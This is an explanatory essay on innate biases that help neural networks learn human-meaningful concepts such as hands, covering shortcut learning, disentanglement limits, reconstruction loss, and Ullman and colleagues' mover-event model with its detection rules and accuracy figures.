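# Innate biases for learning human-meaningful concepts in neural networks, and how to check what was learned

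## What is a human-meaningful concept, and what would an innate bias toward one be?

People sort what they see into categories such as hand, animal, tool and gaze, and use those categories to follow what is going on. An artificial neural network, a program built from simple units with adjustable connections, also sorts its inputs. Training changes the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the outputs fit a set of examples, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will learn the categories people have. Researchers who study innate biases investigate whether building something simple into the network before training makes it more likely to learn those categories, and how to check afterwards whether it did.

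The standard example is the human hand. In a video of someone making tea, the hands cover a small part of each frame, change shape and disappear behind the kettle, so two images of the same hand may have little in common. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, treat the hand as a feature that matters to the observer although it is inconspicuous and its appearance varies widely. Infants still attend to hands early, especially hands that are handling something. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding in AI Models*, summarise studies in which infants in their first year learn to recognise hands and, along with that, learn that hands make other objects move. Gaze direction is a stranger example because infants have to infer it from the turn of a head and, later,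 from the eyes, rather than see it as a physical thing in the image.

### Concepts, biases and starting points

Philosophers disagree about what a concept is. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, avoids the dispute by asking what concepts do. Concepts classify things. The concept of a metro, for example, applies to the systems in London and Munich but not to a bus. Having a concept also brings abilities. A child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen, though perhaps only with positive numbers at first, so having a concept is a matter of degree.

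A concept in a network does both jobs too. Here, it means an internal state, or a direction in the space of the network's activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input), that sorts inputs into a category and is used by later computation. A network's concept of a hand would be a pattern of activity that rises when a hand is in the frame and that some later step depends on. A pattern that tracked hands perfectly but affected no later step would not count. Freiesleben sets much the same two conditions for saying that a part of a model represents a concept. The part must activate on instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's effect on the model's predictions. To check whether activations sort inputs by a concept, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that read the concept from the activations. To check whether later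 computation uses the concept, they use interventions, which are deliberate changes to the activations.

A concept is human-meaningful when its members, boundaries and uses match those of a category that people have. This is stricter than Freiesleben's notion of a human concept, which requires only that at least one person uses the concept and can communicate effectively about it. By either standard, the set of such concepts changes over time, since nobody had the concept of a smartphone a century ago. A concept can also be useful for prediction without being human-meaningful. The typical texture of a sweater predicts "sweater" very well, and Freiesleben discusses evidence that image classifiers exploit such textures, but people do not recognise sweaters that way.

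An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution over others that fit the same data. Some such preference is unavoidable, because the labels a learner has already seen don't determine the new ones. If it has labels ("hand" or "no hand") for a batch of pictures and must label *m* new ones, there are 2^*m* ways to do so, all consistent with the labels it was given. For twenty new pictures, that is more than a million. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must guess another valid string. One offers "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line. Another offers "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example. Both guesses fit the data equally well. Similarly, a collection of kitchen videos might fit "hand", "bare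 skin below a cuff" and "whatever is nearest the cup" about equally well. A bias toward the human-meaningful concept would make the learner prefer "hand".

"Innate" is harder to define. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, reviews the complaint that people who call a trait innate may mean that it develops in much the same way in many environments, that every member of the species has it, or that it is an evolutionary adaptation, and that a trait can have one of these properties without the others. For questions about the mind, he takes "innate" to mean unlearned. In her *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke counts a cognitive system as innate if it is present and functional at the infant's first effective informational encounters with the entities it applies to.

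The definition of innateness that suits networks is also relative. A property of a network is innate with respect to a concept if it is fixed before the network receives the data from which it learns that concept. A network already trained on millions of photographs therefore brings innate biases to a later task about hands, provided the photographs did not teach it hands, even though all those biases came from training. Carruthers would rightly call them learned in his sense of the word, but the relative sense is more useful here because it isolates the engineering question of what has to be in place before the concept is learned. Ullman and colleagues leave open whether the cue built into their model is innate in infants, describing it as "innate or early acquired", and their model works the same either way.

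Innate properties can also be changed or overridden. Carruthers points out that some are only initial settings, such as infants' dislike of bitter tastes, which many adults learn to enjoy. Others are standing tendencies that a person can override with effort. Networks have both sorts. Further training can completely overwrite a network's starting weights, but its architecture normally stays fixed.

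A proto-concept is a simple built-in detector that starts the learning of a richer concept without being that concept. The term comes from Ullman and colleagues, who think of proto-concepts as anchor points for later development. Their example is a detector that responds when a moving patch of an image reaches a stationary patch and leaves it changed. It has no information about fingers, skin or arms, and it responds to a ball knocking over a skittle as well as to a hand picking up a cup. It is useful because hands trigger it often enough to start the learning of hands.

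### Three ways to match a person's concept

A claim that a network has learned the concept of a hand could be about the concept's members, its boundary cases, or its role in inference. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

Members can be compared by checking, across a set of pictures, whether the network's internal state is on for exactly those that a person calls hands. Philosophers call everything a concept applies to its extension, and the properties a thing needs in order to qualify its intension. Agreement on members is easy to measure but also easy to overrate. Freiesleben imagines a set of pictures in which the basketballs happen to be the only orange objects. A state that separates the basketballs from the rest might be a concept of basketballs or a concept of orange, and no score on that set could be used to tell which. Here "orange" is a decoy concept, meaning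 a different concept that agrees with the intended one on nearly all the training cases.

Boundary cases can expose a decoy. A traffic cone and a blue basketball would settle Freiesleben's example. For hands, useful cases include a surgeon's glove, a prosthesis, a shop-window mannequin, a robot gripper lifting a cup, and a foot holding a paintbrush. A state that depends on bare skin will miss the glove, while one that depends on things being moved will respond to the gripper and the foot. People are unsure about some of these cases, so a network matches them best if it is uncertain about roughly the same ones. Where a person draws the line around hands may also depend partly on what that person has watched. Ullman and colleagues predict that infants who watch an artificial device move objects often enough will form expectations about the device like those they have about hands, but experiments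 would need to confirm this.

A concept also carries expectations, so a person who recognises a hand expects it to behave in certain ways. Treger and Ullman build on experiments by the psychologist Amanda Woodward in which infants attributed goals to agents but not to inanimate objects. If a hand has been reaching for one of two toys and the toys then change places, the natural prediction is that the hand will reach for the same toy in its new position. A lifeless object that had travelled along the same path should repeat that path. A network could label every hand correctly, even gloved ones, and still predict the movements of hands as if they were sliding boxes. It would identify the same things as hands that people do, but it would miss the pursuit of goals that makes hands worth noticing.

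Freiesleben reports the philosopher Florian Boge's idea of a functional concept proxy, an internal representation that plays a concept's role in inference in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. Outside those contexts, the proxy may not play that role. A model can also have an ordinary human concept but use it in a way people would not. Freiesleben's example is a loan-approval model for which buying a bird can make an applicant eligible. The model may have a good concept of owning a pet. But even if pet owners do repay more reliably, buying a bird does not make anyone more creditworthy, and people do not reason as though it did.

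How closely a network's concept must match the human one depends on the network's purpose. A program that counts hands in photographs needs to identify the same things as hands that people do, and little else. If the network has to anticipate what people will do next, the concept's role in inference matters most, but a score on labelled pictures measures that part of the match least.

### Where a bias can sit in a network

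Psychologists who used neural networks as models of development were the source of the idea of sorting innate biases by what they constrain. In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Elman and colleagues distinguished constraints on representations, on architecture and on the timing of development. Elman (1999) explained that under this scheme an outcome counts as innate when constraints at one or more of these levels significantly shape it, given the inputs the environment can be expected to supply. With some adjustment for how engineers now train networks, the scheme gives four places to look for innate biases.

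One is the architecture, meaning how many units there are, how they form layers, and which connect to which. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, each unit connects only to a neighbourhood of units in the layer below, and the same small filter runs over every part of the picture, so a filter that responds to a fingertip on the left will also respond to one on the right without separate training. Architectural biases tend to concern the general form of a solution, as this one does, rather than a particular concept such as hands.

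The initial weights can also carry a bias. *Rethinking Innateness* classes built-in representations as the strongest form of nativism (the view that the mind has substantial inborn content). In a network, this would mean setting the weights by hand so that some unit detects faces from the start. Hardly anyone knows how to write down such weights for a rich concept, so the practical route is to let earlier training produce them. Griffiths and colleagues describe meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many small learning problems until its weights become a good starting point for new ones. Such networks can learn a formal language from a few examples, and their biases can differ entirely from those of the same network trained from scratch.

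A designer can also put the bias into the training objective, the formula that scores the network's errors. If the objective penalizes every mistake equally, confusing a leopard with a cheetah counts as much as confusing it with an elephant. Giving smaller penalties for confusing similar things pushes the network toward the similarities the designer cares about. A related method is the internal teaching signal, a training label that the system produces for itself with a built-in detector. The 2012 model of Ullman and colleagues used such a signal to learn to recognize hands.

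The last place to introduce a bias is the choice and order of the data. Classifiers have learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, and adding pictures of huskies on grass would weaken that solution without changing the network. Order also matters. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, reported cases in which networks learned best, and sometimes learned at all, only when they began with a restricted capacity that later grew, somewhat as a child's working memory does. In a recent example with concepts, Treger and Ullman trained two versions of a system to predict where an icon would move next, and marked each moving icon as animate or inanimate for only one version. With 320 training examples, the version with the marks reached perfect accuracy, while the other was at about 80 per cent after ten times as many passes through the data. The comparison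 slightly favours the idea of learning concepts in order, because the marks also gave that version extra information directly relevant to the answer. Still, nothing indicated how to use the marks, and the other version could in principle have learned the same distinction from the data.

A learner's built-in tendency to attend to some inputs over others, such as infants' tendency to watch hands doing things, is an innate bias even though it acts by changing the data the learner receives. If a teacher selects the examples instead, the bias is in the environment.

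### The old dispute over innate ideas

Carruthers traces the debate over innate knowledge to Plato, who held that the soul knew the Forms, such as Goodness, before birth and has to recollect them. Descartes and Leibniz thought that God had placed the foundations of mathematics in the mind. Locke and Hume answered that all concepts come from experience. Darwin later gave nativists natural selection as a more respectable source of inborn knowledge.

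Empiricists and nativists (also called rationalists) now agree that learning needs something unlearned to start from. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, call this the acquisition base. Empiricists largely confine it to sensory and motor representations plus general-purpose learning mechanisms. Nativists add abstract representations and learning mechanisms specialised for particular subjects.

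Nativists differ greatly about how much is innate. The philosopher Jerry Fodor went furthest. In *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, Rule and Piantadosi (2025) reconstruct his argument that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about it, and that a learner who can already state the right hypothesis already has the concept. Fodor concluded that nearly all concepts with a word of their own, including *carburetor*, are innate. Among other objections, Rule and Piantadosi reply that most concepts have internal structure and that having one is a matter of degree, so people do learn new concepts in an important sense. Spelke's position is far more modest. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2024) proposes at least six inborn systems of core knowledge, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry. Part of her evidence is that rats raised in the dark avoid an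 apparent drop the first time they see one. The knowledge she proposes is abstract and sparse. For example, she notes that young infants' representations of objects do not distinguish a toy duck from a shoe. Margolis and Laurence want a richer innate base, including attentional biases and specialised rules of thumb that are not concepts.

Empiricists have a serious complaint that calling knowledge "innate" can stop inquiry into where it comes from. Moore and Lewkowicz (2024), in *How do babies come to know what babies know?*, object that Spelke treats core knowledge as simply a product of evolution and so doesn't explain how it develops in the individual. Spelke thinks their standard is impossible to meet, because it requires researchers to treat all stimulation as potentially crucial until someone rules it out. Empiricists can also point to the pretrained networks that Griffiths and colleagues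 describe, which learned several abilities that many researchers had thought required built-in symbolic machinery.

The hand model falls between the two extremes. Ullman and colleagues write that a complex concept "may be neither learned on its own nor innate". In their account, the learner starts with a simple domain-specific signal and acquires the concept from experience. An empiricist could accept much of this, since the built-in detector works directly on image motion without needing to recognise any object. A nativist will reply that the detector picks out, from all the motion in a scene, just the kind that leads to hands.

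## Why might a network fail to learn a feature that matters to people?

A built-in cue like the one in the hand model is worth having only if networks would otherwise miss hands, or learn them late and badly. There are three reasons to expect this. Some other set of concepts may fit the data just as well. The feature may affect the training objective so little that a network can score well without it. Finally, networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight a little to reduce the error, and this method learns some features far sooner than others.

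### Other concepts can fit the same data

Suppose images of a hand vary only in a few hidden factors, such as how far the hand is open and how far the arm is stretched out. A representation of those images is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate, so that opening the hand changes only one number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee such a representation from the images alone.

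Their theorem concerns any set of two or more factors, *z* = (*z*₁, …, *z*_d), that vary independently of one another and have a probability density. For any such *z* there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f*, from the possible values of *z* onto those same values, with two properties:

- *f*(*z*) has exactly the same probability distribution as *z*.
- At almost every point, changing any one coordinate of *z* changes every coordinate of *f*(*z*). Formally, ∂*f*_i/∂*z*_j ≠ 0 for all *i* and *j*.

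So there are always at least two accounts of where the images came from, one in terms of *z* and one in terms of *f*(*z*), and they predict the same images with the same frequencies. A representation that separates the factors of one account mixes the factors of the other. More data can't distinguish the two accounts, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states that the result holds even with infinitely many samples.

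The proof is easiest to follow for two factors that each have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let *z*₁ be the openness of the hand and *z*₂ the stretch of the arm, and define

*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2.

Each new variable is also normal with variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are independent. In a scatter plot, the points (*z*₁, *z*₂) form a round cloud that looks the same when turned or flipped. But *u*₁ is a blend of openness and stretch that nobody has a word for.

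If the factors are not normally distributed, Locatello and colleagues first convert them to normal variables. They pass each factor through its own cumulative distribution function, which gives a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1, and then through the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. They multiply the result by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries, then undo the two conversions. The conversions act on each factor separately, so all of the mixing comes from the matrix. There are infinitely many such matrices, so there are infinitely many functions *f*.

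The theorem is about arbitrary sources of data, and there are several ways to avoid the limit it sets. Real scenes may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. For example, if the images were linear mixtures of independent sources that are not normally distributed, a learner could recover the sources, by a classical result. Labels help, and known relations between samples, such as the order of frames in a video, can help too. The proof also covers only factors that vary independently, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for factors that don't.

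The blended representation loses no information. Openness is (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2, so the representation still has a direction for it, which later computation could use. But the images don't single out that direction from all the others. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a network will lack the information about hands, but it does give a reason to doubt that the network will sort by hands rather than by something else, unless a bias or a task favors hands.

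Locatello and colleagues also tested six existing methods by training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets of simple images whose true factors they knew. The models were all variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without the true labels.

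### A small feature barely changes the loss

Autoencoders also illustrate the second problem. They learn by reducing a reconstruction loss, typically the squared difference between the original image and the rebuilt one, averaged over all the pixels. In a frame of 360 by 288 pixels, a hand that fills a square about 40 pixels across covers about 1,600 of the 103,680 pixels, or about 1.5 per cent.

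Now suppose the network leaves out the hand and fills the gap with the colour of the table, which differs from the hand's by a fifth of the full brightness range. The squared error is 0.04 at each missing pixel, which adds about 0.0006 to the average. A network that drew the hand perfectly but made the whole frame 2.5 per cent too bright would have about the same error. Details of the hand affect the error even less. A pointing finger 5 pixels wide and 15 long covers only 0.07 per cent of the frame, but whether it is pointing may be the most important thing in the picture.

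Balestriero and LeCun (2024) measured this mismatch on photographs in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*. They split the variation in a set of images into independent patterns and ranked the patterns by how much of the pixel variance each one accounts for. In photographs, the top patterns are mostly broad regions of light and dark. They then trained classifiers on copies of the images filtered to keep only some of the patterns. A classifier given only the top patterns, which carried 90 per cent of the variance, named the object correctly 45 per cent of the time, while one given only the bottom patterns, which carried 20 per cent, was correct 55 per cent of the time. The mismatch was worse for images with backgrounds, for higher resolutions and for finer categories, conditions that fit a kitchen video better than a drawing of a digit.

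This is good evidence that pixel variance is a poor guide to what people care about. It is weaker evidence about hands, because the task was to name the main object in a picture, and a low-variance pattern is not the same as a small object.

Balestriero and LeCun's other experiment gives more direct evidence that reconstruction loss is a poor measure of how useful a representation is. They trained pairs of autoencoders on photographs from ten categories. One of each pair only had to rebuild its images, while the other also had to name the category from the same compressed code. For the same reconstruction error, accuracy at naming the categories ranged from 50 per cent to almost 90.

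Hiding parts of each image and training the network to fill them in helps. Balestriero and LeCun cite an improvement from about 50 to 74 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, when masked autoencoders use this method. They also prove that, for linear networks, adding ordinary random noise to the images instead makes no difference. The best mask size varies between data sets, so someone has to choose it, and that choice is also an inductive bias. Masking stops the network from copying a hidden hand from the input, but the hand still takes up the same share of the pixels.

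Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, see "no reason to assume" that a generic algorithm learning without labels, however powerful, would learn precisely what people need to know, in the order they need it. They suggest that evolution solved this problem by giving the brain a series of different objectives, with early ones preparing for later ones. The lack of a reason to expect success does not show that such an algorithm would fail. Ullman and colleagues came closest to a direct test, finding that general methods for detecting objects did not learn about hands by themselves, even from large amounts of data. Those methods date from 2012, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

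### Gradient descent learns easy features first

A network may learn a feature late even if that feature would reduce the loss. A simple example is a linear model that has to predict *y* = *z*₁ + *z*₂, where *z*₁ and *z*₂ are independent features with variance 1. Both contribute equally to *y*, but the second is ten times smaller in the input, so the model receives *x*₁ = *z*₁ and *x*₂ = 0.1*z*₂. The model computes *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at zero.

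Consider a feature with amplitude *a* and weight *w*. The fraction of its contribution that the model still lacks is *c* = 1 − *aw*. Gradient descent on half the mean squared error changes *w* at the rate *ηac*, where *η* is the learning rate. It follows that *c* shrinks at the rate *ηa*²*c*, and so after time *t*

*c* = e^(−*ηa*²*t*).

A feature's amplitude affects learning speed twice, because a weak input produces a small gradient and each unit of weight then adds little to the output. A feature with one tenth the amplitude of a stronger one has one hundredth of the variance, so the model learns it 100 times more slowly. By the time the model has learned 99 per cent of the strong feature, it has learned about 4.5 per cent of the weak one.

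A higher learning rate won't fix this, because the steps soon become too large for the strong feature and training breaks down. Rescaling the input would work if someone knew which direction held the hand. Rescaling every direction to equal variance doesn't require knowing that, but it amplifies the noise along with the hand.

Very wide networks follow much the same law. Mathematicians describe their training with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) explain in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that the error splits into independent directions. Each decays at a rate set by its eigenvalue, a number that replaces *a*² in the formula above. Balestriero and LeCun observed the same order in deep autoencoders, which learned high-variance patterns first and the patterns most useful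 for recognising objects last.

But a network that learns a feature slowly can still learn it. In the example, the error on the weak feature goes to zero if training lasts long enough, because the strong feature can't substitute for the weak one. When a strong feature can substitute for a weak one, the network may not fully learn the weak one.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the right label. Its *availability* is whatever else makes a model more likely to use it, especially how easily the model can extract it from the input. A shortcut feature is more available but less predictive than the core feature, which is the one the task is meant to be about. A network that relies on a shortcut feature has in effect learned the wrong concept.

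They built data sets in which they could set predictivity and availability by hand. Every example had a core feature and a shortcut feature, each a single number that tended to be positive for one class and negative for the other. Predictivity was the proportion of cases in which the sign gave the right class. To control availability, they multiplied each feature by an amplitude and embedded it in a random direction of a 100-dimensional input. In further experiments, they also passed the core feature through extra random nonlinear layers. They compared each trained network's decisions, over a grid of 900 test points, with those of the statistically optimal classifier. Because the two features were correlated, even an optimal classifier would make some use of the shortcut, so they defined shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut beyond that of the optimal classifier.

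When the core and shortcut features were both 90 per cent predictive, networks relied more on the one with the larger amplitude. If the shortcut's amplitude was large enough, they relied on it even when it was less predictive than the core feature. In one such case, the shortcut was 85 per cent predictive and had 64 times the core feature's amplitude. The bias was larger in deeper networks, and larger in networks with nonlinear units than in linear networks, which were relatively unbiased.

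Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for when this happens in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If feature 1 has the larger amplitude, the network is biased toward it whenever *a*₁*μ*₁ > *a*₂*μ*₂, where *a* is the amplitude and *μ* is the distance of each class's average from zero. For features that are 85 and 90 per cent predictive, *μ* is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the network favours the less predictive feature if its amplitude is only about 24 per cent larger. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

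A version with images is closer to the problem of hands. Each picture contained a circle and a square, and each shape's colour carried one of the two features. The researchers made one shape more available by enlarging it. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, was biased toward the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. In another experiment, the network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. As the background became a better guide to the label, the network's performance on birds in the wrong surroundings fell more than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour each improved the network's performance on these birds.

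A feature's availability depends on more than its size. One of the data sets that Lim and colleagues used consists of handwritten digits, some of which have a 3-by-3-pixel patch in a corner. The patch covers about 1 per cent of the image, less than the hand in the example above, yet the features with the largest eigenvalues in their network concentrated on it. The patch is always in the same place and looks the same every time, whereas a hand varies.

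### The preference for simple functions

The results on availability are part of a larger literature on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions that fit the data. "Simple" often means close to linear. Hermann and colleagues review earlier experiments in which two features were equally predictive, and networks mostly represented the one that a linear classifier could read more easily before training. Sometimes the networks relied on a linear feature even though a nonlinear one was more predictive. Average colour is linear in the pixels, but "hand" is highly nonlinear because no fixed weighting of pixels detects a hand in every position and pose.

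The best-known shortcut of this kind is texture, as with the sweaters mentioned earlier. A network trained on ImageNet might mistake a hairless cat with wrinkled skin for an elephant. Simplicity bias may also be part of the reason deep networks generalise well, but it becomes a problem when the concept people want is more complicated than the alternatives.

How much of this is due to gradient descent is open to dispute. Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no availability bias, but their proof assumes that the examples in each class vary very little. Lim and colleagues dropped that assumption. They studied clustered data in which most examples contain the shortcut and a few contradict it, and calculated how much weight each cluster's direction has in the best possible linear predictor. If the clusters lie at right angles to one another at distance 1 from the origin, the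 size of that weight is *π*/(*σ*² + *π*), where *π* is the cluster's share of the data and *σ*² is the variance within clusters.

Suppose two shortcut clusters hold 45 per cent of the data each and two conflicting clusters hold 5 per cent each. If *σ*² is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.980, which are nearly equal. If *σ*² is 1, they are 0.31 and 0.05, so the shortcut counts about six and a half times as much. Neither further training nor a better optimiser would remove this gap, because the predictor already has the lowest average error it can achieve. This part of the problem comes from an objective that averages over examples, most of which contain the shortcut.

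### When the task requires the feature

If a task can't be done without a feature, a network that gets good at the task must have learned that feature, however small or awkward it is. An experiment in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) supports this. The researchers trained one small network to give two separate answers about each input, one that depended on an easy linear feature and one that depended on a hard nonlinear one. With enough data, the network got both right on every new example, even though the hard feature accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the last layer before the output, compared with more than 50 per cent for the easy one.

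The labels probably explain why the network described by Lampinen and colleagues learned a hard feature, while networks in the shortcut experiments of Hermann and colleagues relied on an easier but less predictive one. The first network had an output that only the hard feature could get right. The shortcut experiments had a single label, which the easy feature predicted nearly as well as the core feature did. If a decoy gives the right answer in 98 per cent of the training examples, then once a network has learned the decoy, learning the real concept can correct only the remaining 2 per cent. A task that involves hands will therefore teach a network the concept of a hand only if the training data contain enough cases in which every easier feature gives the wrong answer.

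A network may fail to learn a feature because it has seen too few examples to justify the added complexity. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) explains this trade-off using a result from Bayesian statistics. After *n* examples, the most probable solution is the one with the lowest value of roughly *nℓ* + *λ* log *n*, where *ℓ* is its average loss and *λ* is its complexity. A simple solution with a slightly higher loss can therefore be more probable than an accurate but complicated one until *n* is large. With made-up numbers, if the accurate solution's loss is lower by 0.01 per example and its complexity is higher by 10, it becomes more probable than the simple one at about 9,100 examples. If its advantage is only 0.001, because the feature is small or seldom matters, this takes about 117,000 examples. The result strictly applies to Bayesian inference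 with many examples, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent need not find the most probable solutions.

By this reasoning, large models should learn many features that small ones miss, since they train on far more data. Balestriero and LeCun similarly conclude that an autoencoder with a large enough code can hold the patterns useful for perception as well as those that dominate the pixels. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues review consistent evidence from small language models, which first learn which word tends to follow which, then longer phrases, and later more complex patterns such as matching nested brackets. Lampinen and colleagues report that the bias toward easy features also appears in transformers, the design behind current language models, and they cite similar findings in larger models with more natural training data. But those findings concern how strongly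 a model represents a feature, and they don't establish how much a task must depend on an inconspicuous feature before a large model will learn it.

A network may fail to learn a feature that matters to people if the feature matters little to its task. A model that predicts the next frame of a video can blur the hand that is about to lift a cup with little increase in its error, but a robot that has to take the cup from someone's hand will fail unless it can find the hand.

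## How can a simple built-in signal teach a complex concept?

Infants learn about hands without labelled pictures. In a lecture available from MIT OpenCourseWare, Ullman notes that they can deal with hands at about three months, well before they learn language. The model that Ullman and colleagues built in 2012 also starts without labels for hands, and it generates its own using a built-in detector for mover events, in which something moving changes something stationary. Hands cause most of these events in the model's videos, so the places where the detector fires can serve as training examples of hands. The same events also teach the model to judge where a person is looking.

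In *Action as an innate bias for visual learning*, a commentary on the paper, Yuille and Bülthoff (2012) begin with the size of the problem that babies face. The world contains an estimated 30,000 kinds of object, and people throughout history and prehistory have probably seen only a small fraction of all possible images. Yuille and Bülthoff consider the model novel because of its innate bias, which is motion that makes something else happen. Their numbers are a good reason to think that a learner needs some bias, which few people dispute, but they aren't evidence of whether this bias works better than others.

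### Detecting a mover event

The detector divides each video frame into square cells of 30 by 30 pixels, so a frame of 360 by 288 pixels has about 115 of them. It reports a mover event in a cell if the cell passes four tests:

1. The cell is stable for at least 2 seconds.
2. Enough motion then enters the cell, and motion flows out of it within 1 second.
3. The cell is stable again for at least 2 seconds.
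4. The cell looks different from how it looked when it was last stable.

Suppose a hand reaches in, grasps a cup on a table and carries it off. The cell that showed the cup now shows bare table, so the detector fires. It fires again where the hand puts the cup down. A hand that sweeps across the table without touching anything passes the first three tests but fails the fourth, because the table looks the same afterwards. A ball that rolls into the cell and stops there fails the second test, because nothing flows out.

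To measure motion, the program uses optical flow, a standard estimate of how pixels shift from one frame to the next. To check stability, it compares the cell's pixels at time *t*, *A*_t, with a running average, *M*_t = 0.3*A*_t + 0.7*M*_(t−1). The cell is unstable while the two differ by more than a threshold. If the cup vanished between two frames, the difference would be 70 per cent of the full change in the first frame afterwards, 49 per cent in the second and about 3 per cent in the tenth. The videos run at about 25 frames a second, so the average nearly matches the cell's new appearance in less than half a second, and the cell can become stable again. For the fourth test, the program compares the strength of the edges in the cell rather than its brightness, so that a change in the lighting does not trigger the test.

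Ullman and colleagues define a mover event as one region *causing* another to move or change, but the program checks only for motion into a cell, motion out of it and a lasting difference there. It doesn't have to establish that one thing touched another. The exact settings don't seem to matter much. Other timings worked about as well, and cells of the same fixed size gave similar detections when hand size varied by a factor of four.

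The cue comes from research on infants, who distinguish between things that move by themselves, things that are pushed, and things that push. Ullman describes an experiment by the psychologist Rebecca Saxe in which seven-month-olds watched a hand move a cup until they were bored. They stayed bored when the hand then moved alone, but a cup moving alone surprised them. So by that age, infants treat the hand as the source of the motion. The experiment doesn't show whether they learned this from mover events.

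### How many of the examples are hands?

The model's data were 30 black-and-white videos totalling about 65 minutes. Some show actors picking things up and putting them down at a table, and others show people walking about or moving their hands freely. One set includes rolling balls. Ullman and colleagues scaled the videos so that a hand was about 40 pixels wide, to match what an infant of three to six months could see from up to 2 metres away.

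The researchers compared the mover cue with four others, mainly on a ten-minute video in which people walk past a table and occasionally move something on it. Saliency picks out places that stand out from their surroundings. Generic objectness estimates how likely a region is to contain any kind of object. Informative fragments are the image pieces that best distinguish regions with people from regions without them. General motion picks out the fastest-moving points. For each of these four cues, the researchers took the 2,500 highest-scoring candidates. The mover detector gives no scores, so they chose 2,500 of its 3,567 candidates at random. A candidate counted as correct if its centre was within 30 pixels of the centre of a real hand.

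| Cue | Candidates that were hands | Number out of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mover events | 64.7% | about 1,618 |
| General motion | 16.8% | 420 |
| Informative fragments | 1.8% | 45 |
| Saliency | 0.5% | 12 or 13 |
| Generic objectness | 0.2% | 5 |

A circle with a radius of 30 pixels covers about 2.7 per cent of the frame, so if one hand were always in view, random points would be correct about 2.7 per cent of the time. Judging by these figures, saliency, objectness and informative fragments may be no better than chance at finding hands. This isn't surprising, since they weren't designed to find hands, but it shows that detecting what is interesting to look at is very different from detecting hands.

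General motion is the more informative comparison because both cues use movement, and the mover cue adds only the requirement that something changes. The mover cue was almost four times as accurate. However, the comparison is slightly uneven because half of the general-motion candidates came from a second video, in which people walk back and forth without handling anything. The mover detector found no events in that video. Ignoring it is a real advantage of the mover cue, but the figures don't measure how much better the cue is within a single scene.

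The difference persisted in the detectors trained on these candidates. When each detector was set so strictly that it found only 2 per cent of all hands, 91 per cent of the places marked by the detector trained on movers were hands, compared with 27 per cent for the one trained on general motion. Saliency and objectness supplied too few hands to train a detector.

### Learning from labels that are one-third wrong

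Ullman and colleagues trained the model's first hand classifier on a separate set of videos that mixed hands with rolling balls. The program cut out a 90-by-90-pixel patch around each mover event and tracked it for 2 seconds. It gave 2,500 of these patches to an existing classifier as examples of the class, along with 2,500 random patches from the surrounding regions as examples of everything else.

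About a third of the class examples were not hands. Even so, 97 per cent of the patches the classifier marked were hands (its precision), but it found only 2 per cent of all hands (its recall). In a video with 10,000 visible hands, it would mark about 206 places, of which about 200 would be correct.

This is possible because the wrong examples have less in common than the right ones. Suppose a particular appearance, such as a fist around a handle, is *r* times as common among hands as in the background. Let *p* be the share of the class examples that really are hands, and suppose that the wrong examples look like ordinary background. Then that appearance is

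*pr* + (1 − *p*)

times as common among the class examples as among the background examples. If the labels were perfect, *p* would be 1 and the ratio would be *r*. With *r* = 100 and *p* = 0.647, the ratio is about 65. The wrong labels bring every ratio closer to 1, but they leave the ratios in the same order, so the patches that look most like hands still come out on top. A detector that marks only the top of the list can be very precise.

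By the same formula, any *p* above zero would be enough with unlimited data, but the classifier has to estimate the ratios from a few thousand patches. With general motion, *p* is 16.8 per cent and the ratio for the fist is about 18. With objectness, *p* is 0.2 per cent and the ratio is about 1.2, which would be hard to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

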